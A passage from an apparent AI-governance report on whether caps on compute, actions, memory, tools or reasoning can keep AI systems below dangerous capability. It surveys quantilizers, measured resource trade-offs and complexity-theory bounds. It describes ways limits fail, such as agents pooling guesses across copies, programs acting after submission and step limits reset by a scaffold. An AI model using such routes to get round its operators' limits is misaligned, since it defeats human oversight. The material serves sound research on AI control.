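Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, each with a flawed score. In one, an agent rewarded for leaning forward learned to fall over instead of moving ahead. In all three games, quantilizers outperformed the agents that maximized the flawed score. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better in the leaning game, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game for which the theory guaranteed anything.

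### When the 1/q guarantee is empty

If one plan in 1,000 from the base distribution is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 has a risk of at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Any system's risk is at most 1, so the guarantee is uninformative here, as it is whenever the base risk is at least q.

Harder tasks require a smaller q. If only one plan in a million solves a problem, q has to be about one in a million for the quantilizer to solve it reliably. To guarantee a risk below 1 percent, fewer than one base plan in 100 million can be catastrophic. Confirming that by testing would require sampling about 300 million plans without a catastrophe.

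Repeated choices weaken a quantilizer's guarantee even faster. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes with q = 0.1 at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of 20 actions can become up to 10^20 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing once over whole plans avoids this, but then someone has to supply a trustworthy distribution over those plans.

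The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. A language model already trained with reinforcement learning to score highly is a poor choice, because much of the selection happened in training, which q doesn't account for. Carey also shows that the guarantee disappears if the score can underestimate actions without limit. A few base actions with huge unrecorded benefits could then keep the average looking acceptable while the top-scoring actions did unlimited damage.

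### Counting actions in practice

Counting calls at an interface is easy. A few lines of code can refuse the 21st call when the limit is 20, or reject an oracle's answer that isn't on the list of allowed answers.

A limit on the number of actions may cover only part of a task. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes a computer-use agent with a limit of 100 steps in OSWorld. When the agent reaches the limit, the scaffold clears its memory but leaves the computer as it is, and the work continues. The limit was there to keep the context short, and it doesn't bound the number of actions per task.

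A limit on each agent's actions doesn't cap the total for a group of agents, just as a token cap on each account doesn't cap the total across accounts. If 1,200 agents may each make 20 guesses at a four-digit PIN, they have 24,000 guesses in total, and by dividing the numbers among themselves they can try all 10,000 possible PINs.

The actions a program takes after an AI submits it are even harder to count. One call could install a program that sends a request every minute, or 525,600 requests a year. An operator can count these actions, whatever code they come from, at the point where requests leave the sandbox or commands reach the robot. This doesn't work once the program is running on somebody else's machine.

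The amount of search behind an action is the hardest quantity to observe. An operator who draws n samples knows n, but a model can compare many options in its reasoning and then make a single call. Capping its reasoning tokens only partly limits that search, since a model like GPT-6 Astra still does well when it has to answer immediately.

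## How one resource makes up for another

An agent that runs short of one resource can often make up for it with another, and the exchange rate determines how much a limit achieves. A determined developer will probably make up for a tenfold cut in training compute if that takes fifteen times the run-time compute, but the cut may still limit capabilities if it takes a million times as much. Premise 3 is a claim about these rates. Researchers have measured some of them, mostly for two resources at a time and on tasks that a program can score.

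### Four kinds of dependence

A small language model with eight tries at a programming problem can match a model more than four times its size with one try. A limit on model size alone would therefore do little to stop someone who can run the extra tries.

One resource can also be useless without another. Notes saved to disk don't help a model if the scaffold never copies them into the model's context. An operator can keep the model from using the notes by deleting them or blocking the copying.

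Some resources can be used to get others. For example, an agent that can spend money can rent compute. Developers can also use run-time compute to improve training. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes how a developer can have a model work on a task at great length, then train models on the improved results.

Finally, one resource can cap another by arithmetic:

number of actions ≤ actions per hour × hours

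An agent limited to 60 actions an hour for eight hours can't take more than 480 actions, whatever other resources it has. The number of copies times the compute per copy can't exceed the total compute, so GovAI expects developers who use more compute per request to be able to serve fewer copies at once. Such a cap doesn't need experimental support, but it has to cover every agent.

Limiting a resource is less effective when other resources can replace it or be used to buy more of it. It is more effective when other resources are useless without the limited one, or when the limited one sets their maximum.

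### Equal-capability curves

An equal-capability curve joins every combination of training compute and run-time compute that gives the same capability. On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and run-time compute on the vertical axis, the curve for an easy task lies near the lower left corner, and the curve for a harder task lies further out. A cap on training compute is a vertical line that the developer has to stay to the left of. The cap keeps the system below the dangerous level H only if the whole curve for H lies to the right of that line.

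On logarithmic axes, a straight sloping curve means that the exchange rate between the two resources never changes, so enough of one can make up for any cap on the other. An L-shaped curve has a vertical arm, where more run-time compute no longer saves any training compute, so run-time compute can't make up for a cap on training compute to the left of that arm. Many measured curves look like an L with a sloping stretch at the corner. In *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Epoch AI, 2023), Villalobos and Atkinson call the length of this stretch the span of the trade-off. A cap limits capability only if it cuts a resource by more than the remaining span.

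### When a limit on one resource can hold

Economists describe the bend of such a curve by its elasticity of substitution, written σ. A high elasticity means that the two resources are nearly interchangeable, and an elasticity of zero means that they work only in fixed proportions. The standard formula with a constant elasticity, here giving both resources equal weight, is

C = (0.5 × x^r + 0.5 × y^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

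Suppose a limit holds x at 1, the dangerous level is C = 10, and the system can get any amount of y.

At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and C = (0.5 + 0.5√y)². C reaches 10 when √y = 5.32, so the system becomes dangerous when y is about 28. At an elasticity of 1, C = √(x × y), and the system becomes dangerous at y = 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and C = 2/(1 + 1/y). C approaches 2 as y grows but never reaches it, so no amount of y makes the system dangerous.

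| Elasticity | C when y = 10 | C when y = 100 | y needed for C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 28 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | about 4,100 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | none is enough |

A limit on one resource can therefore cap C by itself only when the elasticity is below 1, and even then the cap may be too high. The cap is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the limit, or 2 times the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 and 16 times at 0.8. At 0.8, the operator would have to lower x from 1 to less than 0.625 to keep C under 10.

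The invented cases that introduced premise 3 fit this scheme. The elasticity is 1 when capability is the product of two resources and 0 when it is the smaller of the two. The scaling law for pretraining is a real example. Its terms for parameters and training text combine in the same way as x and y, with an elasticity of about 0.74, so a developer with only 5.8 trillion tokens of text could never get the loss below 1.862 by adding parameters.

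Elasticity can vary along a real curve. A straight slope on logarithmic axes corresponds to an elasticity of 1, while the arms of an L correspond to 0. Someone who measured only the sloping stretch would conclude that no limit could hold, or, if they measured only an arm, that a small cut was enough.

### Training compute against run-time compute

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives an early measurement of how training compute can replace run-time compute, using Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, Jones then varied the run-time search from 1 position to 512. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed only about a fifteenth of the run-time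 compute to play equally well, until the search was down to a single position. The largest training runs took about 10^17 FLOP, a billionth of the American threshold for language models.

Villalobos and Atkinson extended the Hex results and added data on language, images and computer code. They expected that most language tasks, except those that need particular facts, could be done with a tenth of the training compute if run-time compute increased 10 to 100 times. Combining techniques might cut training compute by a factor of 100 or 1,000. As Hex players approached perfect play, the trade-off shrank until neither resource could make up for a shortage of the other.

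Tasks with easy, automatic checks were the exception. For these, they estimated that a developer could make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut in training compute by using 100,000 to a million times the run-time compute. They had seen this trade only in programming problems and formal proofs, and they had low confidence in the estimate because it extrapolated over twice the range of their data. When the system could submit only ten of its programs for checking, the possible cut in training compute fell to tenfold, and it took 28 times the run-time compute. Hacking is also easy to check, so a cap on training compute is probably weaker against it than against most other harms.

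Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked when a developer with a fixed total of FLOP should train a larger model and when to let a smaller one work longer. A model with M times the parameters costs M times as much to train on the same text and M times as much to run. If the developer keeps the small model instead, the FLOP saved can multiply its run-time compute by

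M + 3 × (training tokens / run-time tokens) × (M − 1)

"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger, allowing each the same total compute for training and use. If the models will generate only 0.16 tokens for each training token, the small model can use 258 times its ordinary run-time compute. At 22 tokens for each training token, it can use only 16 times as much. Using extra run-time compute instead of a larger model therefore makes more sense for someone with a few important tasks, such as an attacker with one target, than for a company with millions of customers.

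The test used 500 high-school competition problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model solved them. Extra run-time compute often let the small model beat the larger one on the easier levels, but it helped very little on the hardest. The hardest level matters most for a cap on training, because a developer who obeys the cap can't choose the larger model instead.

These early rates agree fairly well. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* sums them up by saying that ten times the run-time compute is often worth three to ten times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* adds that the exchange works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

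### Rates for newer models

Reasoning models and better search methods have since produced some larger effects. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters did better than one with 405 billion on 500 mathematics problems. The small model searched through many lines of reasoning while a second model scored the steps. The best way to search depended heavily on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. Training the scorer also took compute, so the small model's size understates the training behind its result.

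*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) drew rough equal-capability curves from public test results and found the L shape again. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70 percent with 111,300 tokens. Models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (The post gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold.) If the models with less training compute also had 3.2 times fewer active parameters, the balanced choice for a tenth of the compute, 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the run-time compute.

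That comparison mixes models of different designs and dates, and outsiders had to estimate the training compute of most closed models. A cleaner comparison is between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which came out on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer service, the smaller model gained more. These rates of gain come from only two settings per model, but they suggest that on some hard tasks a cap on training compute also makes run-time compute less useful, while on easier tasks run-time compute helps make up for the cap.

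Ruiloba Portilla concludes that longer reasoning weakens training thresholds but does not break them, because in every period scores levelled off at some token budget, though that budget has generally grown. Ruiloba Portilla finds it harder to dismiss the possibility that developers use run-time compute to generate training data. The cost of reaching a given score on one standard set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year, so long, high-quality reasoning to train on is becoming cheap.

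The rate may also differ between kinds of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* examines Ord's reading of two OpenAI charts for a mathematics contest. A hundredfold increase in run-time compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66 percent. On that reading, matching the run-time gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doubts that the charts support this conclusion, because they have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis.

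Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, varied three quantities together: parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k. They fitted formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, tested on eight simple tasks. One formula adds a term for attempts to the scaling law for pretraining:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

Here L measures how far the model is from being certain to succeed within k attempts. The best plan was to train a much smaller model on far more text than usual and use the saved run-time compute for extra attempts. The run-time compute needed for one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model is enough for 70 attempts by a 1-billion-parameter model.

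As k grows without end, the last term of this formula vanishes but the terms for N and D remain, so a cap on training sets a ceiling that more attempts can't raise. Roberts and colleagues also fitted a second formula, which treats each problem as having its own chance of success and in which the share of problems solved approaches 100 percent as k grows. Under both formulas, it is best to train much smaller models on more text, but the two have opposite implications for premise 3. A good fit over the tested range doesn't show whether there is a ceiling beyond it.

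### One long run against many short ones

Run-time compute depends on the length of each run and the number of runs, and on some tasks one can barely make up for the other. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of connections between points and asked which of two targets could be reached from a starting point. A model has to follow the connections step by step. If its reasoning is too short to get far enough along the path, it can only guess, and voting among many such answers doesn't fix this. For both a small model trained on the task and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, over some range of lengths, making up for a slightly shorter chain of reasoning took many more chains. They also proved similar results mathematically, under certain assumptions.

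On ordinary tests the findings conflict:

- *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared the two approaches at equal compute in 45 configurations, using models with 20 to 235 billion parameters. Reasoning in sequence, where each attempt builds on the last, won in 43. In the most extreme case it scored 76.7 percent on a mathematics contest, against 30.0 percent for separate attempts.
- *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) found the reverse for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On an earlier year's contest, the smaller model scored 53.3 percent with 32 separate attempts and 30.0 percent in sequence with the same budget.
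- *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found separate attempts better in mathematics and programming. It attributes the gap mainly to a lack of exploration, since a model that continues from its earlier answers tries fewer new approaches.
- *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested tasks that consist of carrying out many steps correctly. A vote among separate answers, with as many tokens as one chain of reasoning, came nowhere near the chain's reliability.

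The conflict probably comes partly from differences between the tasks. Separate attempts help when a problem has several possible approaches and the first may be wrong, while a longer attempt helps when each step depends on the one before. Snell and colleagues found that revisions alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and separate attempts worked best on harder ones. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched the accuracy of separate attempts alone with as little as a quarter of the compute.

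McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones and worked out how large the total budget has to be before the ten do better. In this analysis, a HealthBench run counts as a success if its answer scores above the median.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, same total | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
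| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

The first two tests consist only of questions. In the other three, the agent works on files or programs that change during the run, and a run that ends too early achieves nothing. A cap on the length of each run would therefore hardly limit an agent that answers questions, but it could limit one that has to work through a computer system. In the percentages for ten runs, a task counts as solved if any run succeeds.

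### Memory, knowledge and tools

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) measured how well repeated attempts make up for a small memory. It compared a 7-billion-parameter programming model given eight tries with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family given one. For each task, a program ran the candidate solutions against some of the tests to choose one, and separate tests were used to check whether that solution was right.

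| Test of programming | 3B, eight tries | 7B, eight tries | 32B, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 58.2% | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 4.3 times less memory and still finished sooner. A chip that generates one answer at a time spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, but it can use each fetched weight for many answers at once. By a simple estimate, an H100 can generate nearly 300 answers in parallel before calculation becomes the bottleneck. A memory cap therefore leaves idle computing power that extra attempts can use.

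Extra tries do not always make up for a smaller model. The 3-billion-parameter model fell short on two of the tests even with eight tries, and some LiveCodeBench problems remained unsolved after many attempts. The table also compares against only one try by the largest model. Without a memory cap, an attacker could give that model eight tries too, so the cap may still reduce what the attacker can do.

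Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, split a fixed amount of memory between a model's weights and the cache that holds its reasoning. They tried about 1,700 combinations on mathematics and science questions. When the weights took up less than about 4.2 GB, a larger model was a better use of memory than longer reasoning. For example, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reasoning for 6,000 tokens beat a 0.6-billion-parameter model reasoning for 18,000. Above 4.2 GB, longer reasoning was better until scores levelled off, and taking a vote among separate attempts also became worthwhile. A very low memory cap therefore both weakens a model and keeps it from gaining much from extra reasoning.

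A model can't easily make up for missing facts by reasoning longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning didn't reliably improve answers to questions that depend on knowledge, and sometimes made them worse. So if a developer filters a topic out of the training data, a search tool or a document in the context is more likely to undo the filtering than a larger token budget is.

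Information and tools can replace a great deal of training compute, as with the more than 20-fold gain from Toolformer's calculator and search engine. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute would. They also argue that basic tools now add less because models are already broadly competent, but that elaborate systems of agents and tools can add more as the model improves. If so, the most elaborate tools depend on training rather than replace it, and a cap on training would also limit what people can get from them.

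### Research compute against research labor

For long-term limits, the most important pair of resources is research labor and compute in AI research as a whole, rather than any pair within a single system. If AI takes over much of this research, the supply of labor could grow enormously while a cap holds compute fixed. Whether progress would then continue depends on how well labor can replace compute.

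Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company will shift toward compute if it gets cheaper relative to salaries, and will shift more if compute can easily replace staff. They estimated two versions of the model, using data on 27 combinations of company and year.

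In the first version, research depends on the raw amount of compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so labor and compute replace each other easily. In the second, research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and these experiments get more expensive as the models grow. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

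If compute stays fixed and labor increases a hundredfold, the equal-weight formula above gives about a 35-fold increase in research effort at an elasticity of 2.58 and no increase at an elasticity of zero. A cap on research compute would barely slow progress in the first case, but would stop it from accelerating in the second.

We can't tell from the data which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate uses better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result.

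Other economic models use assumptions in place of these missing measurements. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution below 1 between the tasks that make up research, and leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments delays all of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists human labor, compute for experiments, run-time compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks.

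### What researchers have measured

The table brings these results together with those from earlier sections.

| Pair of resources | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training and run-time compute | Hex, mathematics, science questions, programming | A tenfold cut in training costs roughly 10 to 100 times the run-time compute, over a limited span |
| Parameters and training text | Predicting text | Elasticity of about 0.74, so each sets a ceiling |
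| Length and number of runs | Mathematics, exams, programming, path puzzles | Direction depends on the task, model and budget |
| Memory and attempts | Programming with tests | Eight tries make up for 4.3 times less memory (Galanti and colleagues) |
| Memory for weights and for reasoning | Mathematics, science questions | Best split changes at about 4.2 GB (Kim and colleagues) |
| Knowledge and run-time compute | Factual questions | Little or no replacement |
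| Tools and training compute | Facts, arithmetic, dates | Tools worth more than 20 times the training, for one old model |
| Tools and tokens | Programming | Richer tools halved the tokens per solved task, for one model |
| Actions and tokens | 15 programming tasks | Feedback from actions beat extra samples, by two tasks |
| Context and number of steps | Simulated apps | Summaries usually lengthened runs; no exchange rate |
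| Research compute and labor | Four companies | Elasticity of 2.58 or about zero (Whitfill and Wu) |
| Clock time and copies | Any divisible job | Known formula, but the sequential share is unknown for dangerous tasks |
| Saved notes and training compute | Card game | Notes helped a newer model more; apparently no exchange rate |
| Number of actions and training compute | None | Apparently no exchange rate |

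The trade-off between training compute and run-time compute is by far the best studied, because companies need to understand it to plan their spending. Nobody has the same commercial reason to find out how much training makes up for a ban on saved notes. Most of the tasks used in these studies are in mathematics or programming, which are easy to score, and few resemble a whole attack or a laboratory project.

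### Why nobody has the full map

The simplest obstacle is the number of combinations. Ten resources at five levels each give 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. With 100 tasks, five runs per task and $10 per run, each combination costs $5,000 to test, and testing them all would cost $49 billion. Testing only pairs of resources would cost $5.6 million, because there are 45 pairs with 25 combinations of levels each, or 1,125 in total. But it could miss harms that need three resources at once. For example, if an attack needs code execution, money and a week of time, the attack will fail in any experiment that varies two of these and keeps the third too low. Goemans and colleagues observe that many advances come from several gains at once, such as a hacking agent that has specialized tools and the run-time compute to try many exploits.

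Training compute is especially expensive to vary because each new level requires training a new model. Researchers outside the large companies mostly compare existing models, which differ in data, design and date as well as compute.

The trade-offs between resources on one task are also a poor guide to those on another. The two gpt-oss models showed opposite patterns on scientific programming and customer service, so someone worried about pathogens can't simply rely on trade-offs measured for software.

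New methods also change how much of one resource is needed to make up for another. Forethought gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, which let older game-playing programs skip moves that couldn't affect their choice. This halves the exponent in the number of positions searched, so a search of 10^12 positions shrinks to about 10^6. After a discovery like that, all estimates of the trade-off from the year before would be wrong. More recently, Goemans and colleagues report that a new way of combining answers let a model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini.

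Tests can also underestimate what a system can do. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve may flatten because the test limited the number of turns or handled long contexts badly, when performance would have kept improving with a better setup. Such a test makes the vertical arm of the L appear too early, so the measured elasticity is too low and the limit seems safer than it is.

### An experiment that would fill part of it

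A useful first experiment would vary four resources on one type of task. A laboratory could train three models by the same recipe with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Training them would cost about $1.6 million at the price used earlier, $140 million for 10^26 FLOP. The laboratory would then run each model with four token budgets, three context sizes and three sets of tools: none, a command line, and a command line with a search engine over a fixed collection of documents. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations.

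The tasks could be 60 hacking exercises in a sealed network, ranked by how long they take a skilled person. A program can check the results, and the exercises represent a real harm. Running each exercise five times for every combination of resources would take 32,400 runs, or about $320,000 at $10 each. For each combination, the laboratory would record the hardest level at which the model succeeds half the time, which is C as defined at the start. It could then draw equal-capability curves for every pair of resources and check whether they move when a third resource changes.

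Half of the money for runs might be better spent on trying to prove the curves wrong. The laboratory would choose a cap, such as 10^23 FLOP of training, and publish the highest level it predicted from its curves under that cap. It would then give the capped model to an outside team with a fixed sum to spend on tokens, copies, memory, tools or new methods. The team couldn't train the model further or use a stronger one. If the team exceeded the predicted level, the laboratory would learn which resource or method it had left out. If several well-funded teams failed, that would be some evidence for premise 3, but only for hacking exercises of this kind and the methods known at the time.

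## What complexity theory proves about limited resources

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or parallel hardware a problem requires as its input grows. Its strongest theorems cover every possible program, including those nobody has written yet. They can therefore sometimes provide stronger evidence for a limit than a team's failure to break it, since the team has tried only the methods it knows. Premise 1, that the harm needs at least a certain amount of some resource, has the form of what complexity theorists call a lower bound.

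Complexity theorists care more about how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n, than about the exact number. When n is 100, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2^n takes about 10^30. Theorists usually call a problem tractable if some program can solve it within a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. They call the class of such problems P.

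### More time or memory solves more problems

The hierarchy theorems, which date from the 1960s, prove that computers can solve more problems when they have more time or memory. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input. The theorem for memory is sharper. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) states that if one memory limit grows even slightly faster than another, some problem can be solved within the larger limit but not the smaller one.

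The proof for time builds a program D that differs from every faster program on at least one input. D takes another program's code, of length n, and spends n³ steps running that program with the same code as input. It then gives the opposite answer. Suppose a program F always gave the same answers as D in only n² steps. If D receives F's code, padded to be long enough, it has time to finish running F and give the opposite answer. This contradicts the assumption that their answers always match, so F can't exist.

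The theorems guarantee that for any cap on time or memory, some problems can't be solved within it. But the problem used in this proof is artificial, and the theorems don't show whether a given cap rules out a dangerous task.

### Trading memory for time

Williams's own result is an exchange rate between time and memory that holds for every program, unlike the measured rates in the previous section. Any computation of t steps can run in memory of about √(t × log t). The best earlier bound, from 1975, was t / log t. Ignoring constant factors, the new result lowers the bound for a computation of 10^12 steps from 25 billion bits to 6.3 million, which is less than a megabyte.

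The method divides the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks, so the whole computation forms a tree of about t/b levels. Storing a result at every level would take about t bits in total. The method instead recomputes results when it needs them, using an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024, which reuses the same memory at every level. The memory required is then about

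b + (t/b) × log b

which is smallest when b is about √(t × log t).

Williams notes that one part of the recomputation procedure takes time exponential in b, which in the example means a number of steps with roughly two million digits. A memory cap alone therefore can't rule out a long computation, though with the known method the computation would never finish in practice. A developer who relies on a memory cap also needs a time limit.

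Even then, nobody has proved that the long running time is unavoidable. Asadi and Cleve's *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) gives a faster way to evaluate such trees that uses slightly more memory. Its running time is a fixed power of the tree's size, but Williams's trees contain tables that are exponentially large in b, so the time can still be exponential.

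The theorem applies to multitape Turing machines, idealized computers that move along their memory one cell at a time. Real computers can jump to any address, and Williams knows of no general bound for them much better than t / log t. For the simplest machines, which have a single tape, the best bound had been √t since the 1960s. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a paper that lowers it to the two-fifths power of t. Because results like these show that less memory is enough, they can only show that a memory cap is less restrictive than previously thought.

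### Work that more processors can't speed up

Amdahl's law limits the parallel speed-up of a job whose sequential share is known. Complexity theory studies whether any method could make that share small. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if a circuit of reasonable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows no faster than a power of log N, where N is the input size. For an input of a million symbols, log N is about 20, so (log N)² is about 400 layers. The paper calls all other problems inherently serial.

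One example is Rule 110, in which a row of cells changes step by step according to eight simple rules. Predicting a cell after N steps seems to require working through all the steps, because the pattern can imitate any computer. Predicting colliding billiard balls seems to require the same, because someone could in principle arrange them to work as a computer. Both problems belong to a family within P in which either every problem can be efficiently parallelized or none can. Most theorists believe that none can, but nobody has proved it.

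The distinction matters for language models because a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Earlier proofs show that a transformer that must answer immediately can solve only problems that circuits with a constant number of layers can solve, however long the input. Written reasoning removes this restriction because the model reads each token it has written before it computes the next. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that the gain depends on how the number of reasoning steps grows with the input length n:

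| Reasoning steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Little more than with no reasoning |
| About n | Also any task that takes a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking a ball under five cups through n swaps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A cap on reasoning tokens therefore limits serial computation, which extra copies of the model can't easily supply. A wider network can make up for missing layers, but for some problems the only known way is to make it exponentially wider.

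Liu and colleagues hypothesize that progress on many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning and decision making, requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation. They also prove a limit on diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine their whole output many times. If the refining network has a constant number of layers, the model can't solve inherently serial problems (assuming these exist), even with infinitely many rounds of refinement. Someone who limits sequential steps therefore has to know which steps add computing power.

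They acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. This helps explain why GPT-6 Astra still does well without any written reasoning. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, while a network with a hundred layers can carry out quite a few steps on an input of ordinary size. A model that can run code can also have an ordinary processor do the sequential work.

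### Agents defined by their limits

Other theories describe how well an agent with limited resources could possibly do. Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, written in 1987 and posted online in 2013, weighs the benefit of more thinking against the time it takes. In an emergency, a medical program that needs an hour to find the best treatment may be worth less than one that finds a fairly good treatment in a minute. Horvitz criticized complexity theory for studying how long a program takes to finish, when a decision maker needs to know how good an answer the program can give in the time available.

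Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made this idea precise. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action, which is impossible in any complicated setting because working out the best action takes time. A program that eventually finds the right chess move may take 10^50 times too long. They therefore compare programs instead of actions. If V(p, M, E) is how well program p does on machine M in environment E, then

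the bounded-optimal program = the p with the highest V(p, M, E) among all programs that M can run

The resource here is a fixed machine, with its speed and memory, in an environment that keeps changing while the program computes.

Resource limits can change how agents behave as well as how well they perform. Russell and Subramanian mention a theorem about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the game is repeated for a known number of rounds, players with unlimited computing power always betray each other. If their memories are small enough compared with the number of rounds, a nearly cooperative outcome becomes stable.

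V for the bounded-optimal program is the capability of the machine itself, since no other program can do better on that machine. If that value were below the dangerous level, the machine would be safe with any program, which is the guarantee someone would want for a Commodore 64. However, finding the best program is very hard. Russell and Subramanian could do it for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. They also defined a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it matches what the best program achieves on the original machine.

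AIXItl, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, makes each decision by running every program of up to l bits for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will lead to. AIXItl considers only programs for which it has found a proof that they never overestimate, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore does at least as well as any agent within the same length and time limits whose estimates it can prove are never too high.

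AIXItl needs about t × 2^l steps for each decision, far more than the agents it is compared with. If l is 100 bits, about as long as a 13-letter word, and each program runs for one second, a single decision takes about 4 × 10^22 years on one processor. AIXItl shows that a best agent for given limits is well defined, but it does not help calculate how dangerous such an agent would be.

### Why a hard problem can still have easy cases

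A lower bound usually concerns the worst case, meaning that every fast program fails on some inputs, perhaps very rare ones. Even if someone proved that no fast program can find a flaw in every piece of software that has one, an attacker could still break into a network whose administrator never changed the default password. To establish premise 1, a developer would have to show that every case an attacker could use is hard.

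Many of the most important lower bounds are also unproved. Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The problem is to find 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another, given a list of who is friends with whom. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group of 300. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has proved whether a computer can also solve all of them quickly, which would mean that P equals NP.

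Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but doesn't expect to see a proof. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including neural networks with any possible weights. Even then, it might matter little in practice, since programs and neural networks could still solve the cases people care about.

These theorems are also difficult to apply to most of the harms that worry people, because they require a precisely defined problem with an input of length n. Breaking a cipher fits that description fairly well, but nobody has defined manipulating a person in this way.

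### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 and that many lower bounds depended on. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition gives required values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its required value. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. Under ETH, every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero.

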